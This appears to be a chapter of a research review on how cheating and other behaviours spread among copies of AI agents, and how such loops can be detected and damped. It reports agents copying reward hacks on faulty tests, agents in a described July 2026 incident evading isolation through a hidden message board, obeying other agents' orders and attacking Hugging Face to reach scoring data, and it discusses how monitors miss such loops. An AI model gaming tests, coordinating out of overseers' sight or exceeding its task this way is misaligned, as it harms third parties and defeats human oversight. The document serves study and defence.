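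The best evidence that agents copy a cheat because it appears to be permitted comes from experiments that changed only the cheat's label, not its code. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or gave no label. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, but Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

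News about enforcement can also affect whether models break a rule, even when they don't need to learn how to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier under an environmental rule, which they could break by picking a cheaper one. Telling the models that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. But compliance fell significantly in only two of the 12 models when they were told that another company's agent had escaped an audit. Models may therefore respond more reliably to news of punishment than to news that an agent avoided it, although escaping an audit is a weaker signal than open approval.

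The evidence that cheating spreads because agents learn the method comes from cheats that were rejected. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A reviewer can therefore reject almost every cheat and still help cheating spread if other agents can read the rejected code.

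Agents didn't need the example to learn how to cheat, since 44 per cent cheated without one. It may just have drawn their attention to the option. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. This fits the idea that copies find each other's output especially usable, though the two sets of cheats may have differed in other ways.

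Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed. The activity scored 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, but if the 0.35 figure is right, merely seeing a cheat has part of the effect of being told that cheating is allowed.

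Seeing honest work fail can also encourage agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing honest code from six teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. The failures suggested that honest work wouldn't pass, though they didn't show the agents how to cheat or indicate that cheating was allowed.

### Warnings work before approval, not after

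An honest agent can slow the spread by posting a team-chat warning that names the faulty test and the rule. In one experiment, each agent saw unlabeled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. If six agents read each submission, the loop gain, or the number of new cheats each cheat leads to, would be about 4.6 without a warning, 0.9 after one and 0.15 after two. By this estimate, one warning is just enough to bring the loop gain below 1.

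When the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents still cheated despite the same warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. The warning's position also mattered. A warning note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, against 81 without it). A chat message in which the cheater recommended the approach also had almost no effect.

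Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only for information had little effect.

### Does the habit carry over to new tasks?

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem. When Vaid gave them a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose record had also been empty for the first problem.

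The difference almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Of these fresh agents, 39 per cent cheated, against 32 per cent in the comparison group. The habit therefore seems to have been mostly in the context, since the weights never changed. A fresh start removes most of the habit, but an agent that works for days in one long conversation wouldn't get a fresh start.

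### One cheater among 256

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether a cheat could spread through a large group. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to do either.

In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, or by a factor of about 1.4 per round. Where the honest agents posted warnings, cheating had reached only 12 per cent by then.

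Copying can't explain most of the first 11 per cent, about 21 agents per network, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Many of the others were probably reacting to honest code that had failed. The later growth looks more like copying, because 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But cheating neighbours were also more common in later rounds, so this comparison isolates the effect of copying less well than the experiments in which Vaid chose who saw a cheat.

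In the networks that worked on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network had a planted cheater. Whether the same model in the same kind of network produces a growing loop can therefore depend on the task. Two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

### Models that don't copy, and work that dilutes cheating

Vaid tested one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A group of copies of this model would have a loop gain of zero on this task.

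In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat, then showed the cheating models' code to 14 other models as a teammate's work. After reading five examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 per cent. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it saw the error report, it went on to cheat in roughly 15 to 25 per cent of cases. Anderson mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs that should have been separate.

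Hu and colleagues worked out when a cheat spreads along a chain of agents, each of which reads code that passed the tests for the agent before it. Suppose a small share x of the passing code is cheats, and each agent reads k examples. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after reading exactly one cheat, so that it cheats with probability kxθ. If agents pass honestly at a rate u, and never cheat without an example, the new share of cheats is about

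new x = (kθ / u) × x.

The factor kθ/u is the loop gain. With five examples and θ = 0.1, it is 0.63 if agents can solve 80 per cent of the tasks honestly, and 1.67 if they can solve only 30 per cent. Harder tasks raise the gain even if agents are no more willing to cheat, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

In experiments on the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had left, even though all the later agents were copies of an untampered model. In one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Some models that assigned tasks to other agents also favoured the cheaters, whose pass records looked good. This could expose other agents to even more of the cheaters' code.

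If honest work never passes, all the work that passes involves cheating. That was true of Vaid's faulty tests, and it was close to true for many of the agents in the July incident.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some found a place where they could leave messages.

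*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Around 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

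The message board attracted more agents as more of them used it, much as an ant's scent trail attracts more ants. It began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and growth that fast might have served as a warning. Each answer gave the next agent another reason to stay, and each new agent added its own questions and findings.

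The messages also let agents build on work that would otherwise have ended with a single run. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. Some agents ran experiments that risked ending their own runs so that the rest could learn from the results. A lone agent would have gained nothing from such an experiment, but each result posted to the board made its collection more valuable.

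Some habits appeared more than once without copying. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Nobody used the first, but the second filled with messages, and the practice later spread. At least one agent clearly copied it after looking at another's mailbox.

By 10 July most of the messages were about ways to cheat on the tests. Agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about how OpenAI would score them. Early on 11 July one agent posted evidence that an attack could work, and participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The latter figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some took part only briefly.

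Both of Vaid's explanations fit what happened. Agents gave each other the method by sharing working tools, and they seemed to take their peers' example as permission. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Why impossible tasks kept supplying recruits

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

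An agent stops when it solves its task, but one with an impossible task can keep searching until its budget runs out, and the longer it searches, the more likely it is to find the board. Once there, it has little reason to leave and meets few agents that have succeeded honestly. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so some of the growth came from those launches and not from the board attracting agents.

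Many agents already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but they kept going because they believed that a further check, which OpenAI wasn't using, would reject it. This belief spread through the board, much as an empty file once led a group of agents to believe that a contact list existed, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face even though this couldn't improve their scores.

### Why activity fell

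At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The 11 agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Nobody has established why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because they saw no sign that so many agents expected to run out of budget together. The attack had also produced nothing useful for the tests, and at least one coordinator seemed to lose interest. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

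There is little evidence that the loop would have died out by itself, and an earlier episode suggests it would not have. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that agents had been using a previous message board since May. OpenAI cleared it by 6 July, and two days later agents built a new one using a different mechanism.

Clearing the old messages didn't end the behaviour, because the impossible tasks and the agents' tendency to look for one another remained. Training may have strengthened that tendency in the model's weights, which clearing messages doesn't change. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and believes that it began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

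### Imitation, selection or orders?

The figure of over 90 per cent doesn't show how an ordinary agent would have reacted to the board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been easy to influence because the board helped justify what they were doing anyway. Even if "tens of thousands" of agents means only 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the agents didn't choose whether to see a cheat.

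Selection explains which agents were on the board, but not why hundreds of them turned to the same outside company within hours. The day before, many had been trying other ways to cheat. Something they read must have redirected them, though each could have been responding to the same promising discovery rather than imitating the others.

Orders also helped spread the rule-breaking. The agent that took over from the founder sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received assignments from it, either directly or through other agents. Some coordinators appointed recruiters to persuade agents with little budget left to take on risky experiments.

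Wijk and colleagues also looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Agents could have more than one motive. Almost all (97) wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 joined partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These numbers are rough, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. Still, most agents seem to have joined without an order, for reasons that followed from their own task.

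Agents sometimes treated messages from other agents as authoritative. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The same deference could also restrain them. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

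A few agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person and only three to six that considered it. An agent that leaves without posting an objection does nothing to influence the next agent to arrive. Similarly, cheating in Vaid's networks spread much further when the honest agents stayed silent than when they posted warnings.

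To separate the board's influence from selection, researchers would need to know how often agents with the same impossible tasks attack an outside company when they can't read the board. Wijk and colleagues analyzed only agents that had used the board, so their data can't provide that rate.

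## How can a loop be detected early?

The earliest signs of a runaway loop usually appear in measurements of the whole group, such as how fast a behaviour spreads from round to round. Checking agents one at a time tends to miss the loop, because each agent's steps can look reasonable. Most group measures take little compute, but few have a track record on working groups of agents, and the best-known warning sign from ecology did poorly on real beehives.

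### Why checking agents one by one isn't enough

Every ant in Beebe's circle was following a trail correctly, so watching a single ant would not have revealed the problem. Groups of agents are hard to monitor for the same reason. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) explains that influence travels through messages, shared memory and tools at once, and that a bad instruction may change an agent's behaviour many turns after it arrives. A monitor that checks each message separately misses the problem because each one looks harmless on its own.

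Agreement among copies makes a loop harder to detect. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and Alberto Chierici, points out that when copies all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like successful checking. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of good code changes and 20 per cent of faulty ones, and half of all changes are good. If three independent reviewers approve a change, the odds that it is good are 91 to 1. If the reviewers are copies that always decide alike, the log shows the same three approvals, but the odds are only 4.5 to 1, the same as after one approval.

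Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement among copies as a possible warning, especially on new or ambiguous questions. Copies should agree on easy questions, so judging whether agreement is suspicious requires knowing how often they would have agreed without seeing each other's answers.

### Comparing the group with separate copies

Hashemi's song experiment compared its groups with each other and with an independent baseline. A developer needs both comparisons, because if every group goes wrong in the same way, only the comparison with the baseline would show the error.

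Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If a group tips into a loop in one run out of ten, ten parallel runs have a 35 per cent chance of missing the problem, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires 29 runs. The baseline also has to exist before anything goes wrong. In the July incident, a few agents with the same impossible tasks but no access to the message board would have supplied the comparison that Wijk and colleagues lacked. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing the group to do things that could cause harm.

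Developers can sometimes forecast a cascade before they run a group of agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini asked a small open model whether it would share a post. They varied how many contacts the model had and how many of them had shared the post, and asked 200 times for each combination. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

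When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time. For the three other posts, the figure was at most 23 per cent. If every agent had exactly three contacts, each new sharer could pass the post to two more, so the loop gain at the start would be 1.64 for the gun post and at most 0.46 for the others. Forecasts based on such measurements closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents, including the number of initial sharers needed to tip the network into widespread sharing. But these agents had no memory and saw only the post, how many contacts they had and how many of those had shared it, so the measurements covered everything they could react to, whereas an agent at work reacts to far more.

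### How fast is a behaviour spreading?

A monitor can also record the share of agents that do a particular thing in each round and divide it by the share in the previous round. This growth factor was about 1.4 in Vaid's networks, where cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. The share is a better measure than the number of agents. OpenAI launched more agents during the July incident, and that alone would have raised the number taking part.

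One round of growth is rarely enough to detect a loop. In each of Vaid's networks, about 21 agents cheated at first, and growth by a factor of 1.4 per round would raise that to 29 in the next round. If agents decided independently at a constant rate, differences of about 7 between rounds would be common by chance. After three rounds of growth, the number would be 57, which chance can't explain.

The warning time depends on the growth factor. Suppose an alarm sounds when 2 per cent of agents show a behaviour, and people need to act before it reaches 50 per cent. At a growth factor of 1.4, they have nearly ten rounds. At a factor of 12, the estimate for Vaid's teams of 16 with a shared record, they have just over one round.

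Early detection also requires knowing what to count. Nobody would have monitored searches for a contact list that didn't exist. More general measures, such as messages per agent or requests per completed job, would catch a wider range of loops, but they also rise when a healthy group is busy. Growth doesn't prove that agents are influencing each other either, since many of them may be reacting to the same broken test. Isolating a few agents from the rest for several rounds would help distinguish mutual influence from a shared cause.

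### Repetition and loss of variety

A simple program can detect an agent that repeats the same action and gets the same result. It stores a short fingerprint of each action and its result, and raises an alarm when the same fingerprint keeps recurring. This would find a copy that keeps retrying a failed tool call. It would also flag an agent that is sensibly checking every minute whether a job has finished, and it would miss two copies that keep saying goodbye to each other in different words.

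Detecting loops of that kind requires measuring variety of meaning. Counting different words can mislead, because the vocabulary of Kong's groups kept growing while their range of ideas stayed narrow. Low variety of meaning can also be a false alarm, since a group that has found the right answer stops producing new ideas too. It helps to record progress as well, such as the number of tests passed, because low variety with steady progress is probably fine.

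Some loops can be found in the code before any agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks code for paths that can call a model repeatedly with no firm limit. In one project, whenever the model requested a web search, the code added the request to the history and called the model again with that history, so only the model's output could end the loop.

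Hou and colleagues used a program to scan the code of 6,549 projects for loops. It flagged 74 possible loops, and people confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. About 8 per cent of its alarms were false, but this doesn't show how many loops it missed. The program is designed to ignore loops in which agents keep working without making progress if nothing in the code reveals this. A limit on the number of steps would eventually stop such agents, but it wouldn't show that they had been stuck.

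### Nudging the group and timing its recovery

The measures described so far detect a loop that is already running. A group that is still behaving well may also be close to tipping, and slower recovery from small disturbances can be a sign of this. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes a system as a ball in a well. As the tipping point approaches, the well gets flatter, and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed this effect, called critical slowing down, as a warning sign for systems such as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

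The tanh model of opinion groups shows how strong the effect could be. Take one sweep to mean that each copy answers once on average. If the majority m is a small distance d away from its resting point, the copies' new answers reproduce a share of that deviation equal to the loop gain, β(1 − m²). Only the rest fades, so the deviation shrinks at a rate of

r = 1 − β(1 − m²)

per sweep, and after t sweeps it has shrunk to d·e^(−rt).

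If β = 2 and outside pressure slowly builds against the majority, the group tips when the majority falls to about 85 per cent of the copies.

| Copies in the majority | m | Fading rate, r | Sweeps until a tenth of the deviation is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 18 |
| 86% | 0.72 | 0.04 | 63 |

The majority shrinks by only 7.5 percentage points between the first row and the third, a drop that an observer might well ignore, but recovery takes five times as long.

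Observers can look for the slowing without nudging the group, because every group fluctuates a little by chance. When deviations fade slowly, each measurement resembles the one before it, and the fluctuations add up. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the correlation between successive measurements (the autocorrelation) as e^(−r) and the variance as proportional to 1/r. In the table, the autocorrelation rises from 0.54 in the first row to 0.88 in the third, and the variance becomes five times as large if the random disturbances stay the same size.

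This method is less useful for small groups. In a group of 50 with a 95 per cent majority, about 14 copies would have to switch sides to tip the group. With an 87.5 per cent majority, two or three would be enough. A group that small would probably tip by chance before anyone had watched it for 18 sweeps, and nudging three copies could tip it too. The method suits groups of thousands, and it seems wise to nudge a duplicate of the system rather than the one in use.

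### Slowing down in simulated agents and real beehives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measured slowing in a simulated village of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and dropped out if they ran short. The researchers used prompts to remove one value, such as benevolence, from half the agents. They estimated how far the village's stable population was from the level below which it would collapse. Separately, they estimated how strongly each day's population resembled the previous day's.

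| Value removed | Distance from collapse | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The villages rank in the order the theory predicts, with the most fragile recovering most slowly. But the differences near the top are tiny. An autocorrelation of 0.993 means that half of a deviation remains after 99 days, and the simulations ran for only 50 or 100 days. A warning system also has to follow one village as it becomes more fragile, while Zhang and colleagues compared different villages. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) gives theoretical support for watching agents' disagreements in the same way. In its model, disagreements take longer to fade as coordination gets close to breaking down.

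*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of early-warning indicators, using temperatures from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five hives had a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, and five were treated and survived. Each indicator's score was the chance that it would rank a collapsing hive as more endangered than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a reading every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature did best, at 0.66, but even with the best threshold, its alarm went off in all ten hives.

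With only five hives in each group, a useless indicator would typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7, so these results can't rule out a modestly useful signal. Simulations are more discouraging. In a standard model of a bee colony, the expected slowing occurred but took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically clear, and one year of data showed nothing reliable. Groups of agents have an advantage because they can complete thousands of rounds in a single hive season.

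### False alarms and silent failures

Recovery can slow even when no sudden change is coming. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a group with no leaning also recovers more and more slowly as β approaches 1, but a majority then grows gradually from zero. Variance can rise just because the surroundings have become less steady. In the hives, temperature patterns changed around mid-October in both sick and healthy colonies, as autumn set in. For agents, a new batch of harder tasks could have a similar effect.

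Past disasters can also make the signal look more reliable than it is. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will tend to find apparent warnings even where the collapse happened by chance. The Italian test was informative because it included hives that survived.

Other collapses give no such warning. Proverbio and colleagues list three causes: a chance fluctuation that pushes a system into collapse, conditions that change too fast for the system to keep up, and a single large shock. All three seem likely among agents. For example, participation in the July attack jumped after a single post, and measurements of how the group was recovering the day before might not have predicted the jump. Maarten Boerlijst and colleagues showed in 2013 that a modeled population can also collapse without warning if the usual disturbances don't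 push it in the direction in which it has become weak.

### Detectors tested on groups of agents

The most detailed error rates come from Venkatesh and colleagues. After every turn, their detector, CASPIAN, estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, memory, tools and actions, then combines them into a table showing which agents influence which others. It identifies a possible loop when total influence is growing and separate patterns of influence are merging. If the change is abrupt or spreads across several channels, it can raise the alarm immediately. Otherwise, it raises the alarm only if the pattern lasts.

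The researchers ran 727 scenarios in each of four common agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. An attacker planted something harmful in 558 of the scenarios, and the other 169 were normal. The table shows results for one framework, AutoGen, with each detector set to give a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal runs.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading one turn at a time | 41% | 22% |
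| Language model reading ten turns at a time | 61% | 44% |
| Language model reading the whole record afterwards | 71% | – |
| BlindGuard, which looks for odd agents in the message network | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

In the table, the same kind of language-model judge catches far more attacks when it is given more of the record, which supports the case against checking one step at a time. CASPIAN caught 72 to 89 per cent of attacks, depending on the framework and the kind of attack.

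Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, most alarms will be false when real cascades are rare. For example, if one run in 100 contains a real cascade, 10,000 runs will produce about 87 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15 per cent of the alarms will be real. People tend to stop checking alarms when most of them are false.

These were also staged attacks, each with a definite starting moment. A loop that builds up from ordinary behaviour, as on the July message board, may give a weaker signal, which the experiment doesn't test. CASPIAN also measures how influence spreads, not whether it returns to its source. It could therefore set off the alarm when a mistake passes down a line of agents, which is worth knowing about but isn't a loop if none of them report back to the first.

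### Can a copy watch its own group?

Many monitors are language models. *SentinelAgent* (2025), for example, describes an overseer model that watches the network of interactions and can intervene. If the overseer is another copy of the model it watches, it may well miss the same problems the group misses. Using a different model from the same company only partly solves this, since Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture.

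A copy can still be useful as a monitor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) studied models checking work for defects. When the same model did two reviews, 52.2 per cent of all the defects found turned up in both. If both reviews found equally many, the second added 31 per cent to the number found by the first. Neither review would reveal a defect that the model never notices.

A copy's chance of catching an error also depends on whether it treats the text as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error alone in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. This blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. Models corrected themselves more often when prompted to continue with a word such as "But", so they already had the ability to do so. This suggests using a fresh copy as the monitor rather than one that has been working in the group.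 A fresh copy doesn't have the group's history in its context, although it still has the same weights.

A monitor that reads the agents' messages is exposed to the same persuasive text as the agents. Vaid's agents cheated far more after reading a cheat that had been accepted, and a monitor may become more lenient for the same reason. A program that only counts messages, requests or repeated actions can't be persuaded.

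Counting also makes an imperfect monitor more useful. Suppose a copy labels each agent's work as honest or cheating and misses 30 per cent of the cheats. When the true share of cheats rises from 11 to 30 per cent, the copy reports a rise from 7.7 to 21 per cent. The growth factor is still 1.4 per round, because a constant miss rate cancels out. A changing miss rate would distort the estimate. In one of Hu's chains of agents, the comments justifying cheats became more persuasive over time. If that raised the copy's miss rate to 60 per cent by the last round, growth would appear to be only 1.16 per round.

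People have to keep checking some of the labels themselves to find out whether the misses are changing. Zhang and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to label the behaviour of their GPT-4o agents, warn that the two models may share biases. They checked 30 of the labelled extracts by hand and found no errors. This is reassuring but not very precise, because a labeller that gets one extract in ten wrong would still pass such a check about 4 per cent of the time. They would have had to check about 300 extracts to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence.

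## What damps these loops, and what does damping cost?

Several methods can bring the loop gain among copies below 1, but most of them also block some of the useful influence that makes a group worth running. When a behaviour spreads through shared traces, the gain is roughly

k × p × L,

where k is how many copies see each trace per round, p is the chance that a copy acts on it, and L is how many rounds the trace lasts. Hiding traces lowers k, warnings lower p, and deleting old traces lowers L.

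### Judging first and looking afterwards

Copies can't follow each other if each has to commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, groups that never saw recommendation counts gave nearly the same results every time. If agents need the counts, leaving the list unsorted helps. Putting the most popular songs first increased the divergence from independent choices in 12 of the 13 models, by about 65 per cent on average.

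Keeping copies apart also stops them from building on each other's findings. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found some that the other missed.

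Copies can also judge first and then talk. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when this beats a simple vote on the first answers. In their model, a copy that disagrees with the majority withholds its dissent at a rate c, stating the majority's answer instead of its own. At a rate a, a copy that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private. Copies that state their own answers may reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ is how much more often this leads them to the right answer than away from it. If almost every copy is wrong, each round multiplies the correct minority by

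1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

This is also a loop gain, but here a value above 1 is good because it means the right answer is spreading. That requires

c < γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 55 per cent. The correct minority grows by 27 per cent a round if copies withhold dissent 30 per cent of the time, and shrinks by 17 per cent a round if they withhold it 70 per cent of the time.

Mansuri's team tested this with nine models, asking each agent for a private answer as well as a public one. On three of the four task sets, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful. On the fourth set, agents that reconsidered were more likely to abandon a right answer than to find one, so the threshold was zero and honesty couldn't help. A vote on the first answers is safer there, although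 it doesn't correct errors the copies already share.

### Removing bad traces

Agents often copy a cheat even when the shared record marks it as rejected. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting the cheat would work better. The closest evidence is from *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents with bad goals wrote them into a memory that later agents inherited. The goals carried over 71 per cent of the time. Having a Claude Opus model audit the memory reduced this to 34 per cent. Removing the memory reduced it to 11 per cent rather than zero, because the goals could still pass through files. Removing the memory also deprives later agents of everything useful that earlier ones had learned.

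Removing the source of a bad influence may not undo its effects. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had panels of four agents score job applicants, and gave one agent biased instructions for two rounds. The other agents' scores shifted towards the same bias and stayed there after the instructions were removed. This is another example of hysteresis, because by then the bias was in the scores and explanations that the agents were reading from each other.

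*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a correction must be able to follow the same paths as the original influence. This requires a record of which agents read a bad entry and what they then wrote.

If every trace expires, nobody has to identify the bad ones. Suppose six copies read each cheat per round and 10 per cent of them imitate it. The gain is then 0.6 if a cheat stays visible for one round and 3 if it stays visible for five. In Vaid's networks, agents saw only the previous round's code, but cheating still grew by a factor of 1.4 per round on one problem. Expiry also removes good work as quickly as bad work.

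### Random delays, back-off and caps

Suppose 1,000 copies lose their connection to a service and all retry one second later. The service can handle 50 requests a second, and refusing a request takes one-twentieth of the work of handling it. Refusing 1,000 requests takes as much work as handling 50, so the service spends the whole second refusing requests and completes none. The same 1,000 copies try again a second later. The overload can continue indefinitely, even after the original fault is gone.

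Back-off means waiting longer after each failure. It doesn't help by itself, because copies that follow the same rule still arrive together, whether they wait one second or eight. They also need random delays. In the table below, each copy retries at a random moment within a window, and the window doubles after each round of refusals. If n requests arrive per second and n is above 50, the service completes x of them per second, where

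x + (n − x)/20 = 50.

For simplicity, all the copies start each window together.

| Length of window | Copies still trying | Requests per second | Completed in this window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | 53 |
| 4 seconds | 947 | 237 | 161 |
| 8 seconds | 786 | 98 | 380 |
| 16 seconds | 406 | 25 | 406 |

Every copy gets through within 31 seconds, only 11 seconds longer than a perfectly organised queue would have taken. The software should choose the delays, not the model, because copies asked to pick a random delay might well pick the same one. In Ezaki's experiments, copies given the same random identifier tended to make the same choice.

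A cap on how often each copy may send requests stops copies from escalating when they are refused. With 1,000 copies, a cap of three requests a minute keeps the total at or below 50 a second. But a copy using the service alone could then use only a thousandth of the service's capacity. A company also has no way to cap copies other than its own. Reid and colleagues warn that even well-vetted agents can be affected by problems in other organisations' agents through shared services or public signals such as market prices.

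### Limits on turns and spending

Limiting the number of rounds works well against slow loops but badly against fast ones. If one message starts a chain of replies, ten rounds produce about 18 replies at a gain of 1.1, about 800 at a gain of 1.8 and almost 89,000 at a gain of 3. A budget of 500 messages for the whole group would cap the damage in all three cases.

Spending limits can fail to stop slow loops. The nine-day exchange that Shapira and colleagues set up between two agents used only about 60,000 tokens, so a spending limit might never have stopped it, though a time limit would have.

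Limits on each copy don't necessarily limit the group. In the July incident, the agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with a much larger budget, and the work continued. Restarting a group after an automatic stop can also restart the loop if the same messages and files are still there.

Automatic stops also interrupt healthy work, because most alarms are false when real cascades are rare. Pausing a run until someone reviews it is less disruptive than ending it, but it takes up the reviewer's time.

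### Mixing models and roles

Ganesh's team tested agents that wrote and reviewed code, screened job applicants or reviewed research papers over five rounds. Although the agents had different roles, such as checking code for security or readability, the variance of their scores fell by about half or more in most cases. The groups that wrote code reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50 per cent, but some kinds of flaw, such as unsafe redirects to other websites, became more common in the code that reviewers approved.

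Using different models did not noticeably help. Ganesh and colleagues tried all six ways of assigning three models to write and review code, and the groups still amplified particular flaws. Mixed groups also spread hiring bias and widened the gaps between research fields in peer review. Some convergence is desirable when a group is finding the right answer, but these groups also converged on errors.

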